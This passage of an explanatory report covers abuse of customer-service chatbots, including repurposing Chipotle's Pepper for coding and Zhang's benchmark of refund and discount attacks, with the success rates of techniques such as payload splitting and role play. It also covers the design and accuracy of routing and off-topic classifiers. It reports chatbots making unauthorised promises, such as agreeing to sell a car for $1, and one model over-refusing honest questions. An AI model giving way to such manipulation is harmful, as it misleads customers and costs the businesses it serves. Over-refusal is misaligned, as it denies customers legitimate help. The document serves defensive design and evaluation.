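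A claim for breach of contract looks more promising. Chipotle's terms of use forbid people to alter its services except as reasonably necessary to use them for their intended purpose. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, told Gizmodo that sending Pepper's answers to an outside coding tool had nothing to do with customer support. But Chipotle would struggle to quantify its losses, because the service was public and, in Lev-Aritz's view, the extra use hardly affected its costs.

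Lev-Aritz was more worried than DeMarco about Dezendorf's project page, which explained how to do the same to other companies' chatbots and asked for contributions. Lev-Aritz argued that the page could help prove intent in a case under the computer crime law and gave more companies a reason to sue. DeMarco was commenting on the use of a public chatbot, so the two lawyers may disagree less than they seem to. Someone who asks Pepper for a few lines of Python is in a much safer legal position than someone who publishes a guide to reaching a dozen companies' systems.

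Dezendorf had the least favourable view of his own conduct, saying "It's definitely not legal." Chipotle had not sued him when Gizmodo published its article, so no court had considered these arguments. The lawyers discussed only US law.

### What a long coding session costs

Suppliers of language models usually charge by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input. Each new message is sent to the model along with the earlier ones, so a long chat costs far more than several short chats with the same number of messages in total.

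Suppose each request includes *S* tokens of fixed text, such as the system prompt and the returns policy. The user sends *n* messages of *u* tokens, and each reply has *r* tokens. The model then processes this many input tokens in total:

*nS* + *u* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *r* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

It also produces *nr* output tokens. The number of tokens from the fixed text grows in proportion to the number of messages, but the number from resending the history grows with the square of the number of messages.

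Prices vary greatly between models, so this example assumes $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Mara's conversation about her tent takes five short messages, while a programmer who pastes code into the same chatbot sends 60 longer ones.

| | Mara's support chat | Coding session |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages from the user | 5 | 60 |
| Fixed text in each request (tokens) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
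| Length of each user message (tokens) | 50 | 500 |
| Length of each reply (tokens) | 150 | 1,000 |
| Total input (tokens) | 12,250 | 2,805,000 |
| Total output (tokens) | 750 | 60,000 |
| Cost | $0.016 | $3.105 |

The programmer sends 12 times as many messages as Mara and costs Fernhill about 194 times as much. A model ten times as expensive would raise both bills tenfold and leave the ratio unchanged. Some suppliers discount text that the model has recently processed. If Fernhill got 90% off all the repeated text, the ratio would fall to about 88.

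Three dollars is a small sum, but five such coding sessions would roughly double the $16 that Fernhill would spend on a thousand chats like Mara's. A large chain would hardly notice the extra cost, which supports Lev-Aritz's remark about Chipotle's costs. A small shop on a fixed monthly allowance, however, might find its chatbot out of service. Because the cost grows steeply with a chat's length, closing the programmer's chat after 20 messages would avoid about 86% of its cost, as long as the programmer did not open another.

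Costs add up faster with regular use. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, used a figure of $200 in tokens per developer per month to illustrate the bills that large businesses face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At the prices in the example, $200 would pay for 12,500 chats like Mara's. A programmer who moved all that work to Fernhill's chatbot might cost the shop less than $200 a month, since a shop would probably choose a cheaper model than a software company would. But that programmer could still cost the shop more than thousands of customers do.

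An outside program like ChipotlAI Max makes heavy use more likely. Coding agents can send many requests for each instruction from the user, often with whole files attached. DSHR's Blog (2026) cites a headline that such agents use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary AI, though a maximum is a poor guide to typical use. If each of the 824 people who starred Dezendorf's project had run one coding session like the one in the table, the sessions would have cost about $2,560 in total. But a star is only a bookmark, and no one outside the company knows how many people used the program. What Chipotle paid for each reply is not public either. Pepper ran on IPsoft's conversation system, Amelia, whose pricing may work quite differently.

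CX Foundation warned that Chipotle had risked spending significant funds on tokens. A column on longform.social argues that a few stray requests for code and recipes may be worth their cost if the chatbot also wins new customers. The example supports the column's view as long as the requests are few and short. If Mara asked for a camping recipe after her refund, the answer would cost Fernhill less than a cent, and annoying her with a curt refusal might do more harm than that. Programs that send requests all day would cost more, but Fernhill could limit those by volume without judging the topic of any message.

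### Pressure for refunds and exceptions

A topic classifier may fairly easily recognise a programming question sent to a tent shop's chatbot. Requests for money are harder to judge, because refunds are part of the chatbot's job. A false claim of a lost parcel or an invented excuse for a late return can read exactly like a true one.

In the best-known case, in December 2023, Chris Bakke, a former employee of X, got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1. The dealership did not honour the deal. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that was not available. According to CX Foundation, the airline argued in a small claims case that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost. The Air Canada customer had asked an honest question and relied on the answer, whereas nobody could seriously have believed that a new car cost $1. A company therefore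 can't assume that a false promise is harmless just because the chatbot can't pay out money itself.

### Testing 100 attempts to get something for nothing

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) measures how often models give in to demands like these. Its benchmark, from December 2025, has ten invented customer service settings, including an airline, a bank, a hotel and an online shop, each with a system prompt and ten hostile messages. Many of the messages demand free upgrades, waived fees or discounts, but some ask for private records, so the benchmark covers more than the "profit-seeking" in the paper's subtitle.

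Zhang gave every message to five models, which produced 500 replies in total: DeepSeek v3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also scored each reply from 0 to 5. A flat refusal scored 0, and a refusal with a useful alternative scored 3. A score of at least 4 counted as a success for the attacker.

The judges were instructed to give a score of 4 to replies that promised to comply, or made a substantial concession, without carrying out the request. In the example they were given, the assistant agrees to send a private client list but admits that it has no access to one. The models had no tools, so even a reply that scored 5 could only state that a refund had gone through. The success rates therefore don't measure financial losses, though an unauthorised promise alone can harm a company in Air Canada's position.

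Attacks succeeded most often against the airline, about 56% of the time, compared with 28% for the hotel and roughly 13% to 17% for the bank, the car dealer and the electronics retailer. The rate was between 2% and 6% for the housing site, the healthcare portal and the second-hand marketplace. The other two settings, an online shop and a games platform, had lower rates than the hotel.

These results don't show that airlines in general are easy targets, because each setting had its own messages, and ten messages are very few. The healthcare attacks mostly demanded medical records, which a model may refuse more readily than a request to waive a fare difference. The system prompts also differed. The online shop's prompt explicitly forbade the chatbot to create discounts, change roles or carry out encoded instructions. The airline's prompt told the chatbot to reduce travellers' stress and to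 offer goodwill only "within caps", but didn't state the caps. The airline's model therefore had no figure to check a fee waiver request against, though a real airline could supply one.

Zhang compared the models using a regression that adjusted for differences between the settings and between the two judges. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true rate probably lies.

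| Model | Adjusted success rate of attacks | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9–31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1–26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2–19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7–12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9–10.7% |

GPT-5 gave in more than twice as often as GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so upgrading a shop's chatbot to a newer model doesn't necessarily make it more resistant. The ranges for DeepSeek and GPT-5 overlap, so their order is uncertain. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released newer ones, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now.

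The benchmark sorts its messages into five families of technique, each relying on a different weakness:

| Technique | How it works | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Payload splitting | Breaks a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to join | 26.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | Adds pressure, meaningless characters or a link to the request | 19.3% |
| Role play | Claims authority, or gives the chatbot a new role | 12.3% |
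| Obfuscation | Hides the request in a code, symbols or odd spacing | 12.3% |
| Instruction manipulation | Tells the chatbot to disregard its rules | 10.2% |

The bluntest technique worked least often, perhaps because developers have trained models against it for longest. Payload splitting had the highest success rate according to both judges, Claude and GPT-5. They ranked the five techniques in nearly the same order, though Claude gave slightly higher success rates for each. Their agreement makes the ranking more credible but doesn't show that either judge was right, since both models could make the same mistake. Zhang recommends checking such scores against a small set that humans have reviewed.

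Claude, one of the judges, sometimes refused to grade a reply when the message contained an encoded request, even if the reply was a plain refusal. The main text of Zhang's paper says the missing scores were recovered by hand, but an appendix says the analysis left them out. If the appendix is right, the figure for obfuscation is based on fewer replies than the others and could be too high or too low.

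The largest difference from real customer service is that Zhang scored only the first reply. A customer who wants a refund rarely gives up after one refusal. They may add a sad story, claim that another agent already agreed, or come back the next day, and a model that refused at first may eventually give way. Later steps can also help the shop, since an assistant that begins with "Of course, I'll refund that" may look up the order, find that the customer is not eligible and withdraw the offer. The workplace refund tests described earlier are closer to real customer service because the agent can use tools as well as reply.

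## How does a routing classifier decide what to do with a message?

A routing classifier is a model that assigns each message to a category, such as a refund request or a programming question. The category determines which component, if any, answers the message.

It can be written as a function:

*f*(*m*, *h*) = (*k*, *s*)

Here *m* is the new message and *h* is the part of the earlier conversation that the designer includes, if any. The classifier outputs a category *k* and a confidence score *s*, usually between 0 and 1. Ordinary software then acts on this output. For example, the classifier might label Mara's complaint about her broken tent pole "returns" with a score of 0.93, and Fernhill's software would pass it to the part of the assistant that handles refunds.

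Designers usually choose categories based on what they can do with a message. *Text Message Routing System for Chat-Based Applications*, by de Angelo, Zanetti and colleagues, describes four categories for a Brazilian banking chatbot. Relevant questions go to the main chatbot, unrelated questions get a stock reply about what the chatbot is for, small talk goes to a cheaper model, and spam gets no answer. The designers' main aims were to save money and avoid wrong answers, so they had no category for jailbreaks. *Partial intent classification*, by Rathgeb and Freenor, describes an assistant that the technology company TELUS Digital built for a financial firm. The assistant's categories include jailbreaks and out-of-scope requests, as well as common questions with prepared answers.

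### Three ways to build one

One method compares the message with stored examples. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

1. The shop collects example messages for each category and stores their vectors with the right labels.
2. When a new message arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too.
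3. Software measures how closely the new vector points in the same direction as each stored one. This measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when the directions are identical.
4. The labels of the closest examples decide the category. Both the banking system and TELUS Digital's looked at the closest five.

Rathgeb and Freenor calculate the score by adding up the similarities of the neighbours that have the winning label. A message with five very close neighbours about returns would score almost 5, while one with three distant neighbours would score much less.

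A small trained classifier also starts from a vector, but it learns from the examples which combinations of numbers indicate each category. De Angelo and colleagues added a small network with four outputs, one per category, to an embedding model and trained it on 4,259 labelled messages. Classifiers of this kind commonly turn their raw outputs *z* into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

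*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The category with the highest probability wins.

The remaining method is to describe the categories in plain words and ask a language model to choose one. In *A Multi-Agent Support Bot with the OpenAI Agents SDK*, Guernier, a developer at the software company marmelab, gives each category one line, such as "billing, invoices, payments, refunds". This method doesn't need examples, but they can help. De Angelo and colleagues tried it with a small language model, which often answered small talk instead of classifying it. Adding one example of each category to the prompt raised the model's overall accuracy from 54% to 89%. Much stronger models are now available, so 54% is a poor guide to how well descriptions alone work today.

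The methods also differ greatly in speed and price. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) timed a small trained classifier at 0.03 seconds per message and seven language models at 1.6 to 11.8 seconds. De Angelo and colleagues estimated the prices below from what one supplier charged in September 2024.

| | Stored examples | Small trained classifier | Language model with a written scope |
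|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop must supply | Labelled examples | Labelled examples and a round of training | A description, ideally with a few examples |
| How it adds a category | Stores more examples | Labels more examples and retrains | Edits the description |
| Time per message | Under 0.1 seconds | About 0.03 seconds | Often more than a second |
| Price per million messages | $0.32, plus storage | Depends on the shop's own server | $8.52, or $18.10 with four examples |

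Much of the language model's cost comes from processing the same instructions with every message. In the banking test, it processed 115 tokens of instructions with each 40-token message, so the instructions made up about three quarters of the input. But $18 per million messages is little money for a small shop, so the delay probably matters more to Fernhill than the price.

A new shop has no old chats to label, so a written description is the natural place to start. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* similarly recommends the model, which classifies content under any policy a developer writes, when rules change quickly, examples are scarce and speed matters less. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. But changing the policy usually means retraining those classifiers, according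 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*.

Some systems combine a small classifier with a language model. Arora and colleagues ran the classifier several times on each message with random parts of it switched off. If the classifier's answers varied, they sent the message to the language model. This came within about 2% of the language model's performance when the test messages resembled the training data, with roughly half the delay.

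Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built a similar hybrid around a classifier that was already handling tens of thousands of interactions a day. When the classifier is unsure, a language model chooses between the classifier's three most likely categories and "out-of-scope". The researchers varied the share of messages sent to the language model, from a few to all of them. With a model trained for the task, sending more messages hardly changed the results on their own customers' messages, so most of the extra calls would have been wasted.

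### Why "none of the above" is the hardest category

Out-of-scope requests are harder to recognise from examples than requests about returns, because they have nothing in common except that Fernhill doesn't handle them. The shop can collect a hundred messages about returns and expect the next one to resemble them, but a hundred out-of-scope messages about vaccinations, football and computer programs would be little help in recognising one about travel insurance.

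Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a classifier trained only on known categories has to divide all the probability among them, even if none fits. Suppose its raw outputs for a question about football are −3 for returns, −5 for deliveries and −5 for product advice. All three are low, but softmax compares them only with each other and gives returns a probability of 79%.

A classifier can avoid this by giving each category a separate yes-or-no score, which allows it to reject all of them. The usual formula, 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), turns the same raw output of −3 into a score of 5% for returns, and the other two categories score less than 1%.

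Out-of-scope messages are hardest to classify when they resemble legitimate ones. An insurance question about a broken tent pole is closer to a returns request than to a question about football. De Angelo and colleagues' test largely avoided such cases because its unrelated questions came from a general knowledge dataset. One asked which plateau part of Warsaw stands on, which is easy to distinguish from a question about a credit card.

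Adding categories makes the problem worse, because each new category is another that an out-of-scope message might resemble. When Arora and colleagues made the categories more numerous or broader, language models became worse at spotting out-of-scope messages, while the small classifier's performance declined less. Fernhill would do better to describe a category as "returns of items bought from us" than as "anything to do with camping equipment".

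Developers who lack real out-of-scope messages can train a model on artificial examples. Arora and colleagues took ordinary messages, deleted the keywords or replaced them with random characters, and labelled the results out-of-scope. Zaera and colleagues instead showed a language model a real, unaltered message with three wrong categories and trained it to answer "out-of-scope". Both methods teach a model to reject a poor match, but they don't teach it what the public will actually ask.

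### Setting a threshold

The simplest way to allow for "none of the above" is to require a minimum score, or threshold, *t*. The software finds the category *k* with the highest score and accepts it only if that score exceeds *t*. Otherwise it treats the message as out of scope.

Suppose Mara writes, "Will my travel insurance pay for the broken pole?" The question is out of scope because Fernhill doesn't sell insurance. The classifier scores it 0.64 for returns, 0.21 for product advice, 0.09 for order status and 0.06 for deliveries (all scores here are invented). Another customer writes "pole's bust, what now", a legitimate request in an unusual style, and it scores 0.66 for returns.

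| Message | Highest score | Result with *t* = 0.5 | Result with *t* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Will my travel insurance pay for the broken pole?" | Returns, 0.64 | Returns | Out-of-scope |
| "pole's bust, what now" | Returns, 0.66 | Returns | Out-of-scope |

With the lower threshold, Mara gets an answer about the returns policy, which isn't what she asked about but might help her get a new pole. With the higher threshold, the classifier correctly rejects her question but also rejects the other customer's message. That second rejection is a false positive, a legitimate message that a classifier flags. A threshold of 0.65 would get both right, but in the next pair of messages, the one that should be rejected could easily score higher than the one that should be answered.

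The best threshold depends on what happens to the messages that fall below it. At TELUS Digital, a message that did not match a common question closely enough went to the general chatbot, which searched the firm's documents for an answer. If the combined closeness of the neighbours labelled as jailbreaks or out-of-scope passed a separate threshold, the system refused the message even if another label had won. Under this design, Mara's insurance question could reach the general chatbot, which could explain that Fernhill doesn't handle insurance and offer to help with the pole.

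A shop can test a threshold before it affects customers. Databricks, a data and AI company, offers a mode that records what its guardrail would have done, without blocking anything. Fernhill could run a check this way for a few weeks and review the flagged messages before enforcing it.

### From 2017 to learned boundaries

Shu and colleagues proposed the separate yes-or-no scores in 2017, in a method called DOC. In the same year, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest softmax probability to measure confidence. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026) review how the field has developed since then in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*.

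Researchers at first had few realistic messages for testing such methods. In many datasets, every message belonged to a known category. In others, researchers removed whole categories and treated their messages as unknown. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 messages in 150 categories, from bank transfers to jokes, and 1,200 "out-of-scope" messages that fit none of them. Paid online workers wrote both kinds, so they are similar in style. For instance, "Create a contact labeled mom" is out-of-scope, but a request to text mom is not.

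The out-of-scope messages were difficult to collect. When Larson and colleagues asked workers for messages outside the 150 categories, only about 69% of those they received were out of scope. The researchers had to check the messages against the whole list of categories, and any company with a long list of services would have to do the same.

The researchers compared three approaches: adding "out-of-scope" as a 151st category, applying a threshold, and first deciding whether a message was in scope before choosing its category. The best classifiers put about 97% of ordinary messages in the right category, but none caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones. The choice of threshold may have contributed to this, because the researchers picked the value that gave the best results across all categories on a separate set of messages, only about 3% of which were out-of-scope.

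Larson and colleagues worried more about missing out-of-scope messages than about wrongly flagging in-scope ones, because a customer who got a "please try again" message could simply rephrase. That was reasonable for the assistants of 2019, but it is less so for a chatbot that ends the conversation when its classifier flags a message, since a wrongly flagged customer can't rephrase.

CLINC150 is still in use, and its out-of-scope messages are the part of the test that matters most for a public chatbot. *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a study of sorting texts into groups, keeps these messages as a "none" class and notes that two earlier studies threw them away.

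Later methods replaced the single threshold with boundaries. In 2021 Hanlei Zhang and colleagues drew a boundary around the vectors of each known category and treated everything outside as out-of-scope. Xu and colleagues draw two for each category, since customers may ask for the same thing in quite different words. "I want my money back" and "the pole snapped" could form separate clusters within returns. Each cluster has a radius:

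*r* = *μ* + *λσ*

Here *μ* is the average distance of the cluster's training messages from its centre, *σ* is the standard deviation of those distances, and *λ* sets how wide the boundary is. A new message is in scope if it falls within the radius of at least one cluster. Another model then chooses a category only for messages that are in scope, so the number of categories no longer complicates the decision about scope.

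The method beat all seven older ones at detecting out-of-scope messages on three datasets, including CLINC150, but was usually worse than the best of them at sorting ordinary messages. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models that choose the category, but the boundary may also be too tight. They set *λ* to 0.5 on CLINC150, so if the distances followed a normal distribution, about 31% of a cluster's own training messages would fall outside its radius. Those messages would be rejected unless they fell inside another cluster.

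### OpenAI's customer service design

In June 2025 OpenAI released the code for an airline's customer service chatbot, which anyone may adapt for commercial use (VentureBeat, 2025). The *Customer Service Agents Demo* divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. A triage agent receives the customer's first message and passes the conversation to one of five specialists: flight information, bookings and cancellations, seats and special services, general questions, or refunds and compensation.

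The specialists can also pass the conversation on. In one example, a customer changes seats, asks whether the flight is on time, and then asks how many seats the plane has, and a different specialist handles each request.

The agents have two guardrails. A relevance check looks for requests unrelated to air travel, and a jailbreak check looks for attempts to get around the chatbot's instructions. When a customer who has just cancelled a flight asks for a poem about strawberries, the relevance check stops the request. When the customer tries to extract the system prompt, the jailbreak check stops that too. Both times, the chatbot replies that it can only answer questions related to airline travel. An attacker learns little from this reply, but it would baffle an honest customer whose question about a flight was wrongly flagged as a jailbreak.

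Guernier built a support chatbot for marmelab's software with the same toolkit but gave the triage agent an "off-topic" category instead of adding a separate relevance check. This saves a call to a language model on every message. However, the triage agent must decide at the same time whether a request is in scope and who should handle it, which Xu and colleagues advise against when there are many categories. Guernier's chatbot has only five, so the simpler design seems reasonable.

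OpenAI also publishes a ready-made off-topic check for developers to add to their own chatbots. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* lists four settings:

- the language model that does the checking, GPT-5 in the example
- a confidence threshold, 0.7 in the example
- a description of the business and its acceptable topics
- whether the model should explain its decision, which is off by default to save money

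The example description covers customer support for an online shop, including order status, returns, shipping and product questions. Fernhill could use it almost unchanged, but would have to decide whether "product questions" includes advice on which tent to take up a particular mountain.

The model labels a message as on-topic or off-topic and gives a confidence score for that label. The check blocks the message only if the label is off-topic and the score reaches the threshold. In a sample result, a message with a confidence of 0.85, above the threshold, passes because the model labelled it on-topic. Raising this threshold therefore blocks fewer messages, whereas raising the minimum score for a known category, as in Mara's example, rejects more. A developer who confuses the two could loosen a check while trying to tighten it.

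The language model generates the confidence figure as part of its answer. Nothing in the settings ensures that classifications marked 70% confident are right 70% of the time, so a shop would have to test the threshold on its own messages.

### Before the main model or beside it

A check can finish before the main model starts, or the two can run at the same time. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls a check that runs first "preflight" and lists jailbreak detection among the checks that run in parallel. Other checks examine the reply once the model has written it.

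The customer waits for the combined time of the check and the main model if they run in sequence, but only for the slower of the two if they run in parallel. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* gives a typical time of about 1.5 seconds for its default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 7.4 seconds for GPT-5. If the main model takes three seconds, the default check would delay the reply by 1.5 seconds in sequence and not at all in parallel. The GPT-5 check would delay it by 4.4 seconds even in parallel, unless the chatbot showed its reply before the check finished.

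If the check and the main model run at the same time, the model may act before the check flags the message. If Fernhill's assistant issued a refund after one second and the check flagged the message half a second later, stopping the assistant would not bring the money back. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to run the check first when starting the main agent is too costly or risky. Fernhill could let the assistant answer questions about tents while the check runs, but hold back any refund until the check has finished.

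A check that changes the message, such as a filter that removes card numbers, must finish before the main model receives the text, or the numbers will reach the model. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that such changes can also cause errors when several checks run together, since the result may depend on which check finishes first.

In OpenAI's design, input checks run only for the first agent in the chain. If Fernhill attached its jailbreak check only to the refund specialist, a message that came through the triage agent would skip it. Guernier avoids this by attaching the checks to the triage agent and starting every request there. A later tool call could still bring in a hostile product review after the input check has run, so OpenAI recommends placing further checks next to the tools.

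A check can also fail to run, for example because a developer has mistyped the model's name. By default, OpenAI's toolkit then lets the message through. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", although it keeps the chatbot available rather than protected. A stricter setting raises an error instead. A shop that kept the default could run its chatbot for weeks without a working check, much as Gap's chatbot ran with misconfigured guardrails.

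### One message or the whole conversation

Databricks' guardrail examines only the most recent message. OpenAI's jailbreak check examines up to ten turns of the conversation by default, though a developer can limit it to one. OpenAI lists no such setting for its off-topic check.

A classifier needs the conversation history to interpret short replies. If the assistant asks which tent Mara bought and she answers "the green one", a classifier that saw only those three words might reject her answer because it has no clear topic. Without the history, it can also miss a hostile request that a user spreads over several messages, each harmless alone.

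Including the conversation makes each check slower and more expensive. Limiting it to the last ten turns keeps the time and cost per check from growing throughout a long chat, but leaves out the beginning of the chat.

Guernier's injection check combines all of the user's messages and leaves out the chatbot's replies, so it can detect a request split across messages but can't tell which question a reply like "the green one" answers. If a flagged message stays in the history, the check will examine it again with every later message and may flag each of those too. A customer who tried one silly trick and then asked about a real order might never get another answer, even though nobody had decided to end the conversation.

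## How accurate are these classifiers?

A classifier can wrongly flag a legitimate message or miss one that it should have flagged, and a single accuracy figure hides which mistake it makes more often. Suppose Fernhill's staff read 1,000 messages and find that 50 are off-topic. The classifier flagged 60 of the 1,000, and 40 of those really were off-topic. Four measures describe this result:

- Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserved a flag: 40 of 60, or 67%.
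- Recall is the share of off-topic messages that the classifier caught: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it flagged: 20 of 950, or 2.1%.
- F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in the formula 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which gives a low score if either is low. Here it is 73%.

The classifier got 970 of the 1,000 messages right, an accuracy of 97%. But a classifier that approved every message would have an accuracy of 95% and a recall of zero. For systems with several classes, researchers often use macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes equally, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

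### What a profile of the chatbot adds

Copty and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much information about a chatbot's purpose helps a classifier sort messages into benign, out-of-scope, repurposing and malicious. A language model wrote a profile of each agent from the organisation's policies, a description of the agent's role, and the agent's configuration, including its system prompt and tools. If these conflict, the organisation's policies override the role description, which overrides the configuration.

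The profile also sets conditions for using each tool. If Fernhill's policy forbids staff from discussing one customer's order with another customer, the profile would include that rule even if the system prompt left it out.

The researchers then had one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classify 887 samples written for 35 invented agents. They repeated the test with the same messages but changed the information the model received about the agent.

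| What the classifier received | Macro-F1 | Benign | Out-of-scope | Repurposing | Malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The conversation only | 43% | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% |
| The conversation and the raw policies and configuration | 45% | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% |
| The conversation and the profile | 79% | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% |

The raw documents raised macro-F1 by only 2 points, while the profile raised it by another 34. The 95% confidence interval for the 34-point gain is 29.5 to 39 points, so the gain probably isn't due to a few unusual agents.

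The profile came from the same documents, so the gain must come from organising their contents beforehand. Without a profile, the classifier labelled most out-of-scope messages as benign, perhaps because it needs a list of permitted tasks to recognise that a harmless question is out of scope. A shop needs to create the profile only once and update it when its rules change, so this adds little to the cost of processing each message.

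The classifier still confused some classes. Recall for out-of-scope messages rose by 74 points, so it was at least 74% afterwards. Since F1 was 76%, precision was at most about 78%, which means that at least a fifth of the messages the classifier labelled out-of-scope belonged to another class.

With the profile, the share of benign messages labelled out-of-scope rose by about 8 percentage points, while the share labelled as repurposing fell by 16. Honest customers were more likely to get the right label overall, and when the classifier mislabelled them, it more often chose the milder label, out-of-scope. The classifier also missed more repurposing than before, mostly by labelling it as innocent out-of-scope use. That mistake matters little if the chatbot politely declines both.

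### Tests that language models wrote

GPT-5.4 wrote the messages in the Microsoft test. The researchers chose the correct label for each one in advance, so the model did not decide what counted as an attack. Another model, MAI-Thinking-1, rejected messages that did not fit their labels. This step and automatic checks removed 113 of the original 1,000 messages. People reviewed 100 of the remaining messages and agreed with 98 of the labels.

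The checks make the labels credible, but they also make the test tidier than real conversations, because they removed messages without enough evidence for their class. Real customers send messages that are too vague to label. MAI-Thinking-1 also wrote the profiles, so the test may favour messages that fit its interpretation of each agent's purpose. But the researchers made most of the messages moderately or very difficult, and ordinary questions about late parcels may be easier to classify than these.

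*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 systems for screening messages, suggests that generated tests can also favour classifiers related to the model that wrote them. A small model from the company Mistral detected about 97% of harmful messages, well ahead of its rivals, but an altered Mistral model had written some of those messages. When the researchers had a different model reword them, the small model's score fell to 94%, apparently because it had been detecting some messages by the altered model's style. No other system's score changed much. Copty and colleagues reduced this risk by using models from different companies to write and classify the messages.

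They also ran a test that did not depend on generated labels. They recorded more than 10,000 runs of simulated agents under attack, and software checked whether each attack had achieved its goal. A monitor then scored each run. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen run with a successful attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run without a successful attack. The profile raised AUROC from 89.7% to 94.9%. This is evidence that a profile helps, but the test provides little information about false positives because only 97 runs contained no attack.

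A shop might instead give its main model a written scope and do without a classifier. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested 20 open models, each with system prompts for 21 different agents. The results for three of them in English show how differently models behave:

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% |
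| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 99.9% |

Mistral would have turned away more than a quarter of the honest questions. Qwen-3 very rarely turned away an honest question or let through an off-topic one, but the off-topic questions were exam questions, which are easy to distinguish from customer service requests. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers disguised the same questions as in-scope ones.

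### Training a classifier before launch

In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) trained a classifier on invented messages because a new chatbot has no past chats to use as training data. Chua and Khoo work at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which builds chatbots for public services.

They first defined "off-topic" and listed difficult cases, such as very short messages. GPT-4o then wrote more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, about half of them off-topic. The classifier learned to judge whether the message fits the system prompt. In principle, a shop can therefore use it to protect a new chatbot by giving it the new system prompt, without more training.

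The researchers trained two small models. One processes the system prompt and message together, and the other turns each into vectors and then compares them. They tested both models and several simpler methods on 17,201 new prompt-message pairs. About half of the pairs were off-topic, so the false positive rates in the last column can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Approximate false positive rate |
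|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained model, both texts together | 99% | 99% | 1% |
| Trained model, texts separately | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 95% | 99% | 5% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests itself | 94% | 97% | 6% |
| Nearest of six stored examples | 94% | 63% | 4% |
| Similarity between message and system prompt | 97% | 42% | 1% |
| ColBERT, an untrained relevance model | 72% | 73% | 28% |
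| Untrained version of the top model | 53% | 93% | 82% |

The top model is probably less accurate with real customers than on this test, because GPT-4o wrote both the test and the training data. When Llama 3.1 wrote the test pairs, recall fell to 94% for the top model and 90% for the other. Their F1 scores fell to 72% and 83%, respectively, on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests.

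The JailbreakBench result is hard to interpret, however, because the researchers paired each request with a randomly chosen system prompt, so many of the harmless requests would have been off-topic too. If a classifier correctly flagged a harmless history question sent to a tax chatbot, that would have counted as an error.

The agency has used the off-topic classifier internally since September 2024. Chua and colleagues report that the agency's system owners usually set the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, and recommend retraining the classifier on real messages once a chatbot is live.

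A more recent paper, *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), describes an off-topic classifier built at JPMorgan for a chatbot that answers questions about the bank's cash management service. The researchers started with 250 ordinary questions from the live chatbot and had a language model write 250 off-topic ones. Another model tried to tell the generated questions from real ones, and its explanations helped to improve the next batch. They tested the classifier only on real questions, of which people had labelled 154 acceptable and 46 unacceptable.

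The resulting classifier achieved a macro-F1 of 66% and an accuracy of 76%. GPT-5.2, working from written instructions, achieved a macro-F1 of 45%. Approving all 200 questions without any check would give a slightly higher accuracy than the classifier's, 77%, and a macro-F1 of about 44%, just below GPT-5.2's.

The JPMorgan method improves on Chua and colleagues' by making the invented messages more realistic, though a shop can use it only after collecting some real questions. Its test was harder, so its much lower score does not mean that the method is worse. Questions from a bank's own customers are probably much closer to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable than a request for a Python program is. The score is also imprecise, because the test included only 46 unacceptable questions. Still, it is better evidence of how well an off-topic classifier works with real users than the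 99% figures are.

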